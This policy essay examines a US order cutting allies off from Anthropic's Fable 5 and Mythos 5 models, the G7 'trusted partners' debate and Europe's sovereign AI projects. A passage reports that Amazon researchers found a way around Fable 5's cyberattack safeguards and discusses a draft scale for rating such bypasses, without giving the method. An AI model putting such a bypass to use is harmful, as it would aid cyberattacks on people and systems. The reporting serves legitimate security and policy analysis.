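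Commerce lifted the order but did not renounce the power it had used. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). The bureau had imposed the order through a private letter to one company, which needs no public consultation. It has used such letters to stop chip sales to China, so it could presumably cut off an ally's chips just as quickly.

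### Was it a safety recall?

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around some of the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, and that American officials learned of it. They disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same thing.

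Neither account is disinterested. Anthropic was defending a product, and Sacks had publicly attacked the company before. No agreed scale existed to settle the matter, so Anthropic afterwards began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
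- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's evidence suggests the Fable bypass would score low on the first point, because weaker models could match it. Sacks's description of a working "cyber weapon" implies a high score. A government using such a scale would at least have to say which point it was relying on.

The case for calling the order a justified recall rests mostly on later events. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts, though it also blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the American testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. The government asked OpenAI in late June to release its GPT-5.6 models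 to a small group first, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that "eventually a government takes you at your word," as quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

The terms of the order fit this reading less well. If the model was unsafe, an American criminal could misuse it as easily as a foreign one, but the order left Americans free to use it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that Washington may have wanted to withdraw the model from everyone and used export controls because they were available. That would explain the shutdown of Fable 5, but not why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went back only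 to American organisations on 26 June. The nationality restriction also excluded Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

Politics may have contributed to the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, celebrated the order. Allies had no say. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through the review in which the State, Defense and Energy departments consider export licences. The State Department, which handles relations with allies, therefore had no formal chance to object.

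The government probably had a real concern, and the safeguards improved. But Anthropic could have made the same repairs during a pause that applied to everyone, under a law with published criteria. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated on the night of the order that it supports giving the government that power.

### Britain's request and the "trusted partners"

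The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore its access. An anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reported that Washington had rejected the request. Britain received no exemption before the order ended. Insiders had expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone rather than make an exception for one country.

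The allies tried a collective approach at Evian. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Delegates had raised the idea with Lutnick at the opening dinner. The partners might be countries or companies.

This would have been a compute club for models, giving members a benefit that outsiders lacked. But the reports mention no entry requirement, so a government that wanted to join could not have known whether to offer better security, model testing, export controls or money. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said he expected progress in the coming weeks, according to Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study the effects of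 frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, but created no access scheme.

Washington then used the phrase "trusted partners" for a narrower group, and those it approved on 26 June were all American. The order cutting off access ended four days later, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. The presidential order of 2 June lets developers and federal officials choose trusted partners for early access to future models, without any role for allied governments. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, said partners should be part of the process so that they all apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

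Two proposals would give allies more of a voice. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends a transatlantic working group to settle access disputes before they become crises, and a wider coalition to agree on access standards, safety requirements and export controls. It argues that Washington needs parts of the supply chain that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the two companies asked the G7 leaders for an American-led coalition and that Canada agreed. Neither proposal would necessarily stop Washington from sending another letter, unless Congress limited that power or the United States signed a binding agreement.

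The European Commission ended June with less than it had been offered at the start of the month. On 1 July its spokesman said it looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos and had access to an OpenAI model for cyber defence in the meantime. The EU had joined an American supply-chain club the week before by signing the Pax Silica declaration, but this had not brought the access it wanted.

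### Statements and spending

In response to the shutdown, Macron said Europeans would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown with the 2008 financial crisis and warned about vital services that depend on a single provider. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the country's own AI capability the central question for its defence. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

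The practical harm was smaller than this language implies. AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable to Fable, stayed on sale throughout, and that freely available models were only months behind. British hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable into their work lost it without warning, but most could switch to another model. Cyber defence was the exception, because few other models could match Mythos at finding software flaws.

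Much of the European and Canadian activity that people now connect with the order began before it.

| Project | Date | Before or after the order |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's very large computing centres | Announced February 2025, bids invited July 2026 | Planned before |
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | In place by June 2026 | Before |
| Combination of Cohere (Canada) and Aleph Alpha (Germany) | April 2026 | Before |
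| EUROPA, an open model in the EU's 24 official languages | Commission chose the winning consortium in June 2026 | Competition began before |
| Franco-German infrastructure from Bull and Schwarz Digits | 3 November 2026 | After |
| European Future AI Lab (EFAI) | 2 December 2026 | After |
| Joint projects by eight European companies | 3 December 2026 | After |

The Cohere deal came seven weeks before the order, and *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) already presented it as part of a wider effort to find alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, won a Commission competition (Dutch IT Channel, *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*). Companies had entered that competition before the order, so the order cannot have caused it.

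EFAI is the project that the order most plausibly caused. It is a public-private laboratory for frontier models, with more than €1 billion of initial funding, and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The French presidency announced it in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) as a way to advance "sovereign" European research. A day later Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, presented the pledge by eight companies. Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

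The timing and Macron's words in June make some connection between the order and the joint laboratory likely, but the idea of the laboratory is older. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had already drawn up a detailed plan for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together near Geneva. Other American decisions gave Europe reasons to act in the second half of the year. The White House interrupted British testing in September, and the Dutch spent the autumn fighting the MATCH Act, which would restrict ASML's sales. The June order probably made it easier to find money for plans that already existed. After 1946, exclusion likewise strengthened British ministers' existing intention to build a bomb.

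Europe's response was also modest. The Commission kept to its reduced plan for computing centres. Most of the new money arrived in December, nearly six months after the shutdown, and European governments continued to buy American AI.

### Whether the new projects could reach the frontier

Epoch AI estimates the American share of AI compute at more than 70%. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo economic institute, calculates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%, according to DW.

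The gap in spending is wider. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until 2029 to rent computing capacity from xAI, a competitor. EFAI's initial €1 billion would cover about one month of that bill, and the €10 billion of public money behind the EU's computing centres would cover roughly nine months. Meta plans to spend $125 billion on capital projects this year and still has not matched OpenAI or Anthropic. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026.

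These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat. Large companies use much of their compute to serve customers and can use a data centre for years, while a research laboratory needs only enough to train and test its models. EFAI will also have later budgets. Better algorithms may reduce the cost of reaching a given capability, though they also help the leaders. Even so, €1 billion could support good research and perhaps a strong model some way behind the best, but it could not keep EFAI at the frontier as rivals release one model after another.

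Europe would also have to find customers. Public AI's proposal for an "Airbus for AI" noted that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% even in France. A model with few users earns little money to develop its successor, so governments would have to keep paying for development.

A European model would still be trained on American chips, such as Nvidia's. Holding the model's weights would protect Europe from another order like June's, because Washington could not switch them off. But Washington could still block the next shipment of chips, which a European laboratory would need to keep up.

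### Build together, bargain or specialise

Brookings argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change the strategic balance. Supporters of a joint model conclude that allies should pool their money. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford, argues that a multinational partnership would let members preserve their sovereignty and give them more say in how the world governs AI. Its precedents, CERN and Airbus, show that European governments can share the cost of something none would build alone, but neither had to match competitors that replace their products every few months.

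Anton Leicht, the Carnegie researcher who doubted that Washington would sell excluded allies enough chips, sets a higher standard in *The Moonshot*. He argues that if the frontier matters as much as it seems to and America is as unpredictable as it seems, a government that wants sovereignty must compete at the frontier. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He admits that competing would be difficult, since xAI now rents compute to Anthropic and companies near the frontier seem to see little business in being second-best. His argument depends on how much a model one year behind the frontier is worth. Such a model may be worth nearly as much as the newest one for translating documents or writing ordinary software, but very little for finding flaws in a bank's systems before an attacker with a newer model does.

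AI Frontiers makes the best case for bargaining. Frontier developers are short of compute, so Europe could build data centres and energy supplies and offer to host their computing. A developer that relied on European power, customers and staff would have reasons to resist an American order that cut Europe off. Britain could contribute its skill in testing models, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could contribute through their roles in the chip supply chain. This is cheaper than matching American spending and uses strengths that allies already have.

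The events of June give little reason to think that bargaining works. Britain had more to offer on testing than any other ally, yet Washington reportedly refused its request. The order ended after Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed on new safeguards, with no visible concession to any ally. But no ally seems to have tried the strongest form of bargaining. The Dutch government, for example, did not threaten to delay ASML's deliveries to American chipmakers' suppliers, and such a threat would have been hard to justify over an interruption that most people expected to be short. A threat might also lead Washington to replace the partner that made it.

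Specialisation would cost Europe less. DW described proposals for models that handle data from machines or tables, and for tools in medicine and education. Citing Mistral's €12 billion valuation, one industry representative said "a great deal" was possible with such a sum, although a valuation is not money the company can spend. European manufacturers hold industrial data that American developers lack, so this may be the best commercial plan of the three. It would do little to solve the security problem, because a government with excellent factory models would still need someone else's frontier model to find weaknesses in its power grid.

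A mixture of approaches looks most realistic. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move sensitive national security data to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American firm Palantir with a French supplier. Europe has no equivalent of the American frontier cyber models, so allies would have to bargain for them together, and a competent joint laboratory could help them judge what they were buying.

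### What safety rules the projects carry

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that developers put on the European market, whoever pays for them. EFAI and the EUROPA consortium would therefore have to meet its requirements for testing and managing serious risks if they released sufficiently powerful models. The Commission's spokesman said after the June order that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation" with Washington. But the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a publicly funded laboratory kept for its own experiments.

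A joint laboratory could set stricter rules for itself. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, two independent expert boards would monitor whether the work kept to its goals and how the laboratory scaled up and deployed its models, while member countries kept ultimate control. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join EU members at the start, and later members could enter at different levels to protect sensitive technology. Unlike Pax Silica, this plan would bind members' own conduct. But governments have promoted the new European projects mainly on the grounds of independence and speed, which are not arguments for taking longer over tests. Macron told the Paris conference that Europeans could "win this race".

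The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI deals more directly with safety. It aims to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create regular channels for secure access to the most advanced ones. European testers would then be better able to judge a claim like the one Washington made in June, provided Washington gave them access to the model.

After the shutdown, Anthropic promised the US government early access, bypass reports and research staff. Anthropic hopes the arrangement will become a template for coordination between countries. For now, its promises do not require anyone to tell the British government if American testers find a serious flaw in a model that British hospitals use.
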